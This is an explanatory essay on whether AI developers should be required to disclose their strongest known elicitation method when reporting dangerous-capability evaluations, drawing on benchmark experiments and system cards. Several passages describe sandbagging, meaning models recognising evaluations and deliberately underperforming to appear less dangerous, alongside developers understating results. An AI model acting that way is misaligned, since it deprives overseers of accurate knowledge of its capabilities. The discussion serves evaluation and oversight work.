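# Whether AI developers should have to report their strongest elicitation when they disclose dangerous capabilities

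## What elicitation is and what the proposed duty would require

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them, usually before release, for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The results of these dangerous-capability evaluations depend on both the model and how hard the testers worked to draw the ability out of it. Researchers call this work elicitation. It is still unsettled whether the law should require developers to report the strongest elicitation they know of alongside the results they disclose.

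A company has built a model, Heron, and wants to know whether it can break into computer networks. The testers assemble 100 hacking tasks. One team gives the model each task with a single line of instruction and marks its one answer. Heron solves 14. Another team uses the same model and tasks, but gives Heron a command line to run its code, trains it for a few days on worked solutions to other hacking problems, and lets it try every task ten times, counting a task as solved if any try works. Heron solves 52. Both teams recorded their results honestly and marked the answers correctly. The company's safety policy requires extra protections before it sells any model that scores 40 or more, so it would have to add them if it relied on the second team's result, but not if it relied on the first's.

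The 38 points between the scores are an elicitation gap, the difference between a model's score under the reported method and its score under a stronger one. Under-elicitation is testing that measures less capability than the model could show, whatever the reason. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, argues that a claim that gives a result without its method "is really just a claim about a testing configuration".

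### What developers do with the result

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting dangerous-capability evaluations, distinguishes benchmarks from human uplift studies. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Human uplift studies measure how much better people do at a task with the model than with tools they already had, such as internet search. Elicitation affects both, but its effect is easiest to see in a benchmark, where the tasks stay the same and only the elicitation method changes.

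Companies use the results to make decisions they have outlined in advance. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared twelve developers' published safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability that call for new protections, and nine give conditions for halting a planned release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. At "Critical", it must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. OpenAI says it acted on this framework in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level for biology, by strengthening safeguards, expanding testing, working with outside experts and adding security controls. The thresholds can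 change, and in August 2026 the company was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

A high score is stronger evidence of what a model can do than a low score is of what it can't. If Heron solves 52 tasks, it can solve at least those 52, but if it solves 14, that shows only how many it solved with one method. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities that more than 100 participants from 13 countries discussed, says that the worst behavior testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. OpenAI's framework likewise treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound. The elicitation method therefore matters most when the result is reassuring, even though a reader then has the least reason to ask about it.

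### The means of elicitation

Prompting takes the fewest resources of any elicitation method. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompts that encourage a model to think strategically or to break a task into parts. A better prompt changes how the model uses the knowledge it already has, for instance by having it reason in steps before it answers. A bad prompt can hide an ability because of a simple mistake. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) describe a bug that cuts off the end of the task instructions.

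Tools let the model act. The usual ones are a command line, a Python interpreter and internet access. They normally come with a scaffold, which is software that gives the model its tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The model issues a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model chooses its next step. This lets Heron attempt a break-in instead of only describing one, see the error message and try something else. METR's minimum is step-by-step reasoning, a command line whose output the model can see, and some way to handle tasks that involve more text than the model can take in at once. UK AISI also mentions more elaborate setups in which several copies of a model criticize one another's work.

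Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, rather than during training. More of it lets the model reason longer and take more actions before the run stops. If testers set the limit too low, the score partly reflects that limit rather than the model's ability, which is why McCaslin and colleagues want reports to state it. A high limit is not enough by itself. METR describes agents that submit answers without checking them, even with plenty of their compute budget left. Testers can fix this with some training, or with a scaffold that shows the model how much of the budget remains.

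A model is more likely to solve a task if it gets several attempts. If it has probability *p* of solving the task on one try, and the tries are independent, its probability of solving it at least once in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At *p* = 0.1 and *k* = 12, that is about 72 percent. Testers call this measure "pass@12". The choice of *k* varies considerably between companies and tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares what developers report, says that Anthropic gives pass@5 on long virology questions, OpenAI gives pass@12 on hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind runs 10 to 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests.

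The formula somewhat overstates the gain from repeated attempts because it applies to one task at a time. If Heron always solves the 14 tasks it succeeded on and never solves the other 86, ten tries at each task would produce no more successes. Repeated attempts are also less useful to an attacker who can't recognize the good one. A hacker finds out quickly whether a break-in worked, but someone with twelve versions of a laboratory procedure may have no easy way to tell which one is right.

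Fine-tuning means training the finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples. METR asks for at least enough fine-tuning that the model follows instructions, uses its tools and works at a goal competently. Fine-tuning represents what attackers could do if they had the model's weights, the numbers that define it, either because they stole them or because the developer published them. *An Introduction to AI Sandbagging* says it can be unclear whether fine-tuning has elicited a capability or taught the model a new one. It cites a practical cutoff from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety rules, which at one time counted a capability as the model's own if the model could reach it with extra training that cost less than 1 percent of the original training. Heron's second team used worked solutions to hacking problems, which comes close to teaching,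 and a company unhappy with the 52 would surely object on those grounds.

Developers train most released models to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal scores zero even if the model could have answered correctly. A helpful-only model is a version without that training. Testing it shows roughly what an attacker could get after finding a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the refusals. The helpful-only version does not always score higher, however. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safety measures than without them, perhaps because the extra fine-tuning had damaged the helpful-only version. They recommend testing both versions.

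Testers combine these methods, and UK AISI cites research estimating that the gain can match that from five to twenty times more training compute. How much elicitation a test needs depends on whom it is meant to imitate, since a state can build a good scaffold and pay for thousands of runs but a lone amateur cannot. OpenAI's framework therefore aims to elicit what the adversary in its threat model could extract. METR's simpler rule for choosing among methods is that testers with several versions of the model or scaffold should use the one that performs best.

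### Why a score comes out low

Weak effort is the most common cause. METR's guidelines distinguish "spurious" failures, such as refusals, software bugs and formatting errors, which a little work would fix, from "real" ones, which have no obvious fix. A hurried team leaves many spurious failures unfixed, and these lower the model's score. Thorough work takes money and time, as *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes, and McCaslin and colleagues describe teams running these tests under intense pressure to meet commercial release dates.

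A developer may also understate a model's capabilities on purpose. *An Introduction to AI Sandbagging* describes an imaginary company whose private tests show that its model is far better than people at changing political opinions. The company knows which persuasion test the European regulator will run, trains the model to do badly on it, and gets the regulator's approval. The essay compares this to Volkswagen, which fitted diesel cars with devices that cut emissions only during official tests. Heron's maker could understate its model's capabilities much more simply, by leaving the model unchanged, keeping the 52 private and publishing the 14.

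Models can also underperform without anyone at the company intending it. Some can now recognize a test, and O'Brien warns in *Evaluation Awareness* that this allows them to adjust their answers and appear less dangerous. In another of the essay's invented cases, a company trains its model to value profit, and the model infers that it should score low because its training data includes documents stating that evaluations are expensive and that models must stay below certain scores. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe a route that doesn't require such reasoning. Training a model not to refuse may remove only its open refusals, leaving it to perform below its ability without saying so.

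Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation, whether the developer arranges it or the model produces it, though definitions vary. Taylor and colleagues define it as a model concealing its true capabilities, while the essay calls it "strategic underperformance" and excludes accidental underperformance. Under the essay's definition, a model that learned wrong answers from weaker models' transcripts in its training data is not sandbagging, although its score is just as misleading.

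Elicitation also serves two purposes in these cases, which Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes. One is to bound what a human adversary could get by modifying or working with the model. The other is to bound what the model might do when something in real use triggers behavior that the tests did not. The techniques are similar, but a tester who has matched the skill of every plausible hacker has not ruled out that the model was holding back.

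Outsiders would see the same reported score, 14 out of 100, whichever of these causes was behind it. A duty based on what the developer knows would most affect the company that has seen the score of 52. A team that never tried stronger elicitation would have no stronger result to report, and neither would a developer whose model hides an ability from it.

### To use, to report, to describe

A duty to *use* the strongest elicitation governs testing and is separate from a duty to report which elicitation was strongest. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which METR quotes, accept such a duty to use when they commit to evaluating with at least state-of-the-art elicitation. That means the best method available in the field, whether or not the developer knows of it. "Strongest *known* elicitation" is narrower and means the highest-scoring method among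 those the developer knows of when it reports.

A duty to *report* the score would require Heron's maker to disclose the 52, but would not by itself require any mention of the ten tries or the fine-tuning.

A duty to *describe* the method would require a developer to explain how it elicited a capability. McCaslin and colleagues drafted a standard of this type. At a minimum, a report must cover the prompts, how testers sampled answers, any tools and scaffold, and any fine-tuning. Full credit requires much more detail, including the fine-tuning data and the limits on computation. The standard covers the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation, so a company could in principle describe a one-line prompt perfectly without ever trying a better method.

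A reporting duty is hard to apply when the developer knows of a method but has not run it. Suppose Heron's product team has built an excellent scaffold for paying customers, but nobody has tested it on the hacking tasks. There is no score to report, and a company that prefers not to know the score can avoid running the test. The duty therefore has to require the developer either to run the method or to disclose that it knows of a stronger method and has not tried it. METR's guidelines contain a voluntary version of the second option, in which the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically.

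The proposed duty would require a developer that discloses a dangerous-capability result to also disclose the score under its strongest known elicitation, and enough about the method for someone else to judge it. Much of this is uncontroversial as good practice. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends that evaluation reports document the elicitation procedure, and seven of the twelve policies METR compared include an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities. The question is whether a statute or a regulator should require it, as United States patent law requires inventors to disclose the best way they know of carrying out an invention. Lawmakers would have to decide who receives the disclosure, how it is checked and what happens if it is false.

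A developer may prefer the low score because, as Singapore AISI observes, these assessments determine whether systems costing billions of dollars can be deployed. It may also have reason to want the high one. McCaslin and colleagues expect candid reporting to earn public trust, and a company that underestimates its model will release it without the protections it needs.

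## How much elicitation changes a measured capability

A duty to report the strongest known elicitation would matter little if stronger methods usually added only a percentage point or two. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found gains ranging from nothing to nearly 30 percentage points, depending on the task, the model and how weak the first method was.

### The gap as a formula

Let S(*e*) be a model's score on a fixed set of tasks under elicitation method *e*. If the developer reports its result under method *r*, and *s* is a stronger method, the elicitation gap is

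G = S(*s*) − S(*r*)

For Heron, the gap is G = 52 − 14 = 38 percentage points. Both scores have to come from the same model and the same tasks, or part of the gap comes from those differences. Readers also need to know whether a source gives the gap in points or as a percentage of the first score, because 38 points is a 271 percent increase on Heron's 14 but would be only a 63 percent increase on a score of 60.

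### Repeated attempts

The number of tries alone can change a result. A model that succeeds on each independent try with probability *p* has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* chance of succeeding at least once in *k* tries. If it has a 5 percent chance of breaking into a system on any one try, it has a 23 percent chance of at least one success in five tries, 40 percent in ten and 64 percent in twenty.

If a safety policy requires extra protections at a 50 percent success rate, this model is below the threshold with 13 tries (48.7 percent) and above it with 14 (51.2 percent). The number of tries needed to reach a threshold *t* is ln(1 − *t*) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up, where *p* is the success rate on a single try. The model is the same at 13 tries as at 14, so a threshold of "50 percent success" is incomplete unless the policy also specifies the number of tries.

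Testers don't know *p* and have to estimate it. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, run each task *n* times, count the *c* successes, and compute

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no success. With three successes in 12 runs, pass@1 is 25 percent and pass@5 is 84 percent. They then average over the tasks, so that easy and impossible tasks each keep their own success rate.

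The simple formula assumes the tries are independent, but they aren't if the target changes between them. Wei and colleagues give the example of a login page that locks the account after several failures, where an attacker effectively gets one attempt. Someone analyzing a copied program on their own computer can start over as often as they like.

Hard tasks also increase the number of tries a model needs to reach a given score. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss on capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles solved by finding a hidden string. From a curve fitted to its scores, they estimated that it would need 367 tries to reach 75 percent on the professional-level set. A model with a 5 percent chance of success on every try at every challenge would need 28. They think a well-funded group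 searching open-source code for flaws could make hundreds of tries, but that needing so many would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much the gain from extra submissions depends on knowing which answers are right. They let models submit several answers per run, and in half the runs told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the extra submissions added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. The 9-point gain relies on a generous scoring rule, which counted a run as solved if any of its answers was correct. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, models reached a correct answer and then moved away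 from it.

### More computation

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and testers usually stop a run after a set number. Until late 2025 this cap seldom mattered much, because most models got stuck well before they reached it. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published with the testing company Irregular in March 2026, reports that this is no longer true for hacking. The testers raised the cap to 50 million tokens per attempt and added a tool that condenses the record of a long run to fit what the model can take in at once. Raising the cap from 10 million tokens to 50 million let models solve an additional 8 percent or so of the tasks.

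Success rates rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled, so each further gain cost twice as much as the last. Still, a run at the 50 million cap cost only about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, five runs on each of 100 tasks would cost about $5,000. Some of Irregular's hardest challenges cost close to $100 a run, but a company that spends billions on a model could afford that.

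McFadyen and colleagues, who also work mostly at AISI, looked at other fields. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with one shared scaffold, ten runs per task. A run ended when the model used up its tokens, kept repeating the same answer or, in the runs with feedback, got the answer right. They compared the score at the budget that published evaluations typically use with the score at their own, larger one:

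| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

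The two large averages have margins of error of about 10 and 11 points, nearly as big as the gains, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only twelve problems. HealthBench scores barely changed with more than 600 times the usual budget, so a developer that reported the score at the usual budget would have left out almost no gain from longer runs.

The software rows need more careful interpretation because their typical budgets were already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports a gain of about 25 percent on the same two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Both figures can be right, since one comparison starts from a very low budget and the other from a high one. An elicitation gap therefore means little unless its starting point is reported, and a developer can make its gap look small by measuring it from a baseline other than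 the method behind its headline score.

Hacking results changed the most. AISI measures a model's "time horizon", here the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes 80 percent of the time. For frontier models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is partly extrapolated, because the longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours, according to AISI's account of its time-horizon estimates. The suite is also becoming too easy, since Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of its longest tasks even at 2.5 million tokens. A bigger budget can't add much to a score near 100 percent, so a small gap between budgets on such a test is weak evidence of how well the testers elicited the model.

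The best way to spend tokens is also changing. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total token budget. Splitting the budget added 18.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam but only 2.8 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, and newer models generally gained less from it. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. A company that keeps using last year's best elicitation method may therefore under-elicit this year's model without noticing.

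### Different scaffolds

The evidence on scaffolds is more contradictory. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) held the model fixed and varied the scaffold on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that an assistant answers by using tools such as web search and file reading. Changing the scaffold moved the accuracy of Anthropic's Opus by as much as 28 points at the second difficulty level. This was the largest difference among many comparisons, so it doesn't show how much scaffolds usually matter. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but at the harder level the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds.

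*Built on Broken Assumptions* (BOBA, 2026) found nothing comparable in programming. It compared a simple scaffold, mini-swe-agent, with three others on 58 chains of coding requests, in which each request builds on the code left by the one before. None of the three raised the first-attempt success rate of any of the four models tested. Depending on the pairing, 67 to 90 percent of the chains got the same verdict under both scaffolds. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, broke tests it was supposed to leave working in 26 percent of chains with the simple scaffold and in 36 to 62 percent with the alternatives. With only 58 chains, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of a few points, but it would probably have detected a 28-point effect.

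One plausible reason for the difference is that all these coding scaffolds give the model a command line, and a recent model needs little else to edit software. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, partly supports this by concluding that a minimal scaffold with well-chosen tools can nearly match a full framework. But it also lists scores for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, ranging from 23.2 percent with one scaffold to 38.8 percent with another. Those scores come from separate reports rather than one controlled experiment, so other differences in set-up may explain part of the 15.6-point gap.

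For hacking, the strongest setup may combine several scaffolds. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) compares structurally different scaffolds on the same challenges, using one model and the same budget per challenge, to see whether they fail on the same ones. It concludes that a combination beats any single scaffold. But unless the tester also fixes the total budget, a combination gets more tries than a single scaffold, so some of its advantage could come from ordinary repeated sampling.

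Older estimates compared elicitation with progress in the models themselves. UK AISI, for example, cites a gain equivalent to using five to twenty times more training compute. *Frontier Lag* cites METR's 2024 work, which found that elicitation made a much larger difference than model version on some agent tasks. That pattern doesn't hold throughout the survey. With the scaffold held fixed, moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 raised the score by 24 points, more than the difference between GPT-4o's best and worst scaffolds. The newer experiments are more useful for a reporting duty because they measure gains on particular tasks, while a single multiplier hides how much those gains vary.

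### Fine-tuning

OpenAI made the most thorough published attempt described here to find out what fine-tuning could add to a dangerous capability. Before the company publicly released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. They first rewarded compliance with harmful requests until the model refused almost none. They then trained one version on biology, with web browsing and data from experts, and another on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

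On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version fine-tuned for biology exceeded the expert baseline of about 20 percent. On finding errors in laboratory protocols, the fine-tuned version still scored below the experts, despite training data made for that task. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser, so much of the gap between the two versions reflects knowledge the model already had or could look up.

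The hacking version hardly improved, and its small gain on professional challenges was within the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues then tried training on a stronger model's successful solutions, having the model choose the best of several possible next steps, and allowing repeated attempts. None of these added more than four points. In biology, taking the most common answer from many runs added nothing. Wallace and colleagues give sensible reasons for the hacking result. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, browsing helped it make progress only 4 percent of the time, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management, which OpenAI had already trained it extensively to overcome.

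Wei and colleagues achieved a much larger gain with far fewer resources. In eight hours on one H100, a data-center chip, they raised the hacking score of an open-weight Qwen model by more than 40 percent relative to its baseline, without outside data or a stronger model. They used repeated attempts and longer runs, let the model rewrite its own prompt after a failure, trained it on its own successes, and let it revise its scaffold. However, the tasks were easier because they came from a competition for high school students, and the test set had only 36 of them. The model was also smaller and had received less training as an agent, so it probably had more room to improve.

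The OpenAI study could not establish the "worst-case" risk named in its title. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their scaffolds simple, and that either could have left capability undiscovered. OpenAI also had a stake in the result, since a release depended on it. Still, publishing the methods and failures helps outsiders far more than a score alone would, because they can see which attacks the team did not try.

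A finding that elicitation adds little also becomes less informative as models improve. In 2025 every version of gpt-oss scored zero on OpenAI's simulated networks unless it received hints. In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British institute and its American counterpart, tested the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer planned to release the weights. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The networks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable with those for gpt-oss. But the failure to improve gpt-oss is weak evidence about what the same training would add to a model that is already much more capable.

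### Why the strongest score is still a lower bound

Let C be the score the model would get under the best possible method. Then

S(*r*) ≤ S(*s*) ≤ C

Reporting S(*s*) informs a regulator about the first difference, the gap G, but leaves the second, C − S(*s*), unknown. The second could be zero or very large, and no number of disappointing experiments can establish which, because the next method might work.

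A model's score may stop rising before testers have found the limit of its ability. On the hacking challenges in McFadyen and colleagues' data, all ten models were still improving when they hit the 50 million cap. HealthBench scores did level off, but the researchers warn that a different scaffold or way of dividing the computation might still raise them. Their own results lend this some support, since repeated submissions raised HealthBench results by 14 points when they scored each answer as pass or fail, although longer runs had added almost nothing to the ordinary score. A model that deliberately hides an ability can also produce a flat curve, and detecting this takes different techniques.

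A score treated as a lower bound on a model's capability can also be too high. If a team tries thirty methods and reports the best score, part of that score may be luck, especially on a small test. On a set of 36 tasks, one lucky solution raises the score by almost three percentage points. Running the best method again on new tasks would correct for this. A model with internet access might also find a published solution instead of solving the problem, which is why Wallace and colleagues blocked every website they could find that contained one. If a score relies on telling the model when it is right, it is a lower bound only for users who can check the model's answers.

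### How often published studies omit the method

Readers can't judge any of this if a study doesn't report how its testers elicited the model. *Frontier Lag* measures how often academic studies leave this out. Its search for papers dated between January 2022 and April 2026 returned 112,303 records, of which 18,574 were studies that evaluated a named language model on an applied task. A language model extracted the details from each paper, and two people independently coded a sample to check the results.

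Only 2.2 percent of abstracts about models with a reasoning mode stated whether it was on. The figure was 21.2 percent for full texts, which are a fairer test because abstracts are short. Among papers on models that could use tools, 5.6 percent disclosed whether the model had any. Papers disclosed prompting much more often, at 71.9 percent. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (1.18 percent) disclosed every setting that applied to their model. This share rose from 0.6 percent for papers published in 2023 to 3 percent for those from early 2026.

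The audit had the full text of only about a quarter of the papers, and medicine and education are overrepresented among those. It reran no experiments, so it doesn't show how many conclusions would change under stronger elicitation. *Frontier Lag* includes an illustration in which a score on a programming benchmark falls from 80.8 percent to 9.9 percent as the set-up gets weaker. That drop is not a measured elicitation gap, because six of the nine steps are estimates and the other three also switch to an older model.

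Most of the papers are also by academics testing models they didn't build, often through a public service that hides some of the settings. A developer testing its own model has the full record of what it ran.

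## What developers disclose about elicitation now

Developers publish part of that record in system cards, also called model cards, which are reports that accompany a new model and describe its training, tests and safeguards. The amount of detail about elicitation varies between companies, and often between tests in the same card.

### OpenAI's cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) makes one general statement about elicitation that covers about twenty dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI tried "a variety of elicitation methods", including scaffolds and prompts where relevant, and treats the scores as a lower bound. The card adds that more prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds could bring out more capability. It doesn't specify which methods the testers tried on each test, how much the scores differed between methods, or whether OpenAI knows of a stronger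 method than the ones it used.

Some individual results come with much more detail. When OpenAI's experts had the model attack a browser and an operating system, they ran it in Codex, the company's own coding scaffold, with web access and up to 64 copies working as subagents. The experts could not give it ideas. After 29 hours the model had a working attack on a browser build that lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, OpenAI reports results for one try and for four. With four tries, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2 percent of the challenges, compared with 68.7 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

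In biology, whether a model reaches a developer's threshold can depend on how testers count refusals. On a set of 60 questions about the practical know-how needed to make a biological weapon, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3 percent, below the 80 percent expert baseline that OpenAI uses as its threshold. When OpenAI counted the 16 refusals and evasive answers as correct, the score rose to 90 percent. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested the model before release, leaves refused questions out of its scores, which here would give 38 out of 44, or 86 percent.

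OpenAI also ran a helpful-only model on its hardest biology tests, which assess whether a model could help experts design new threats. One test asks the model to predict how mutations change the function of SHP2, a human protein. The ordinary model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only model 0.35, both below the threshold of 0.60. OpenAI discloses both scores and puts the higher one in its results table. This is a small version of the proposed duty, but it covers only two versions of the model, not every method OpenAI knows.

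Another low score is harder to interpret. In a test of picking which of five designed proteins binds to its target, both versions of GPT-6 Astra scored zero, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6 percent. One of the five was always correct, so someone who knew this could guess right about a fifth of the time. OpenAI didn't tell the model this, but a zero from a more capable model could easily reflect a problem with the set-up. The card describes one flaw, a variable name that gave away the number of correct answers, but that would raise scores. OpenAI is retiring the test.

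OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes capability tests at maximum reasoning effort as giving "an upper bound of capabilities", whereas the GPT-6 Astra card calls its scores a lower bound. Both can be right if the upper bound applies only to the reasoning settings that OpenAI offers. A better scaffold or further training could still raise the scores, so attackers might exceed the August figures.

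OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17. It separates the tests that informed its ratings from those included only for information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the ratings for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and the High level in both biology and AI self-improvement. Elicitation matters more for the finding that the model is below Critical in biology than for the findings that it reached these levels, because a company that has already declared a threshold crossed gains little from a low score. Mowshowitz notes that scores on the High-level biology tests fell slightly from the previous model, and worries that the model may recognize tests or sandbag on them, although a small drop has many possible explanations.

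### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the rest

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable has additional protections that stop it from performing some biology and cybersecurity tasks. A low score for Fable in those fields could therefore reflect the protections rather than the model's ability, so readers need to know which configuration the testers used. Anthropic's announcement of a later version, *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports scores with safeguards on unless it notes otherwise, and refers readers to the system card for the methods. Testing with safeguards on is reasonable for general performance benchmarks, since customers get the model with its safeguards, but it would be wrong for estimating what someone could do with a stolen copy.

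Google DeepMind spreads the information over several documents. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is meant to provide "essential information". The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, sets out how the company identifies dangerous capability levels and detects when a model reaches them. The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* applies the framework to one model, explains which attacks the company considered, and warns that its estimates of harm are highly uncertain. A reader trying to connect a threshold to a test and a score may need all three kinds of document.

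In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had published about elicitation. It used the European Union's Code of Practice as its reference point and recorded which techniques each company mentioned. Three companies mentioned some:

| Technique | Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | OpenAI (GPT-5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Virology | Hacking, AI research | Hacking, deception |
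| Tools | Weapons-related tests, hacking | Hacking | Hacking |
| Scaffold | Hacking | Yes, tests not specified | Hacking, AI research, deception |
| Limits on tokens or time | Flexible token limits in hacking | Not listed | Time limits in AI research |
| Helpful-only model | Weapons-related tests | Yes, tests not specified | Not listed |

Google DeepMind reported its time limits in useful detail. It gave its model either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, about 32 hours in total either way. This detail matters because McFadyen and colleagues found that dividing the same total time differently can change a score.

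For the other five companies, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the entry is "Not Mentioned". The entries cover only what the companies published, so any of them may have elicited its model well without saying how. The xAI entry concerns Grok 4. In the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), xAI commits to evaluating model behavior for risks from malicious use and loss of control, so a developer can publish a card about severe risks and still leave elicitation out. The comparison is a year old, and companies may have changed their practice since. But the institute noted that OpenAI's GPT-5 card listed techniques without specifying which tests used them, and the general statement in the GPT-6 Astra card still has this gap.

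Some developers publish no results for which they could report an elicitation method. According to an earlier comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025), DeepSeek reported no biological or chemical evaluations for its R1 model, while Anthropic reported more than ten for Claude 4 Opus. A duty to report elicitation only when disclosing a result would demand a lot from Anthropic and nothing from DeepSeek. It could also encourage companies to disclose fewer results, unless the law required them to run and report the tests.

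### A correction that Anthropic volunteered

Anthropic's reporting in 2025 was detailed, but its earlier reporting was less reliable. In October 2024 the company acknowledged that some of its dangerous-capability evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques. Its examples were best-of-N, in which the model produces several answers and the tester keeps the best one, and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason in steps before answering. Both techniques were standard and took few resources. Anthropic said it believed the resulting elicitation gap was small.

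Readers could not tell that Anthropic's evaluations had left out chain of thought. An outside reviewer who studied the company's policy and evaluation report, and talked to its staff, concluded that Anthropic did use it. The documents discussed elicitation in general terms, and the reviewer inferred the specifics.

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the correction, and a year later the Future of Life Institute found that the company was describing prompts its testers had improved by analyzing the model's failures. But outsiders learned of the problem only because Anthropic chose to tell them. A duty to report the strongest known elicitation would have required the company to give the stronger score, or to state that nobody had tried the stronger method, instead of saying it believed the gap was small.

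Developers also make smaller corrections. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publishing the card, because it had misconfigured the original evaluations. It recorded the change and the reason in a public change log. HealthBench doesn't test a dangerous capability, but the same kind of mistake could affect any test.

### What a reporting standard asks for

The STREAM standard is a more precise way to judge a card. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. It has three items on elicitation and three on the resulting scores. The table applies them to OpenAI's written description of the SHP2 test.

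| What STREAM asks for | What OpenAI's description gives |
|---|---|
| The exact model version | "GPT-6 Astra" and "a new helpful-only model", with no more specific label |
| The safety measures active in the test, and any changes to elicitation because of them | Scores for the ordinary and helpful-only models |
| The elicitation techniques, in sufficient detail | The data that the model received, but no prompt, tools or token limit |
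| Representative statistics, such as a mean or maximum | An average over three datasets |
| The uncertainty and the number of runs | Neither |
| Results under alternative conditions | The second model version |

OpenAI does well on the items about safeguards and less well on those about method. Its description of another test, on packaging viruses used in gene therapy, is better because it lists a Python environment, a local computer and web search. OpenAI can evidently describe its tools for at least some tests without revealing anything dangerous. If details would help an attacker, STREAM lets a developer omit them from the public report as long as an independent body has seen them.

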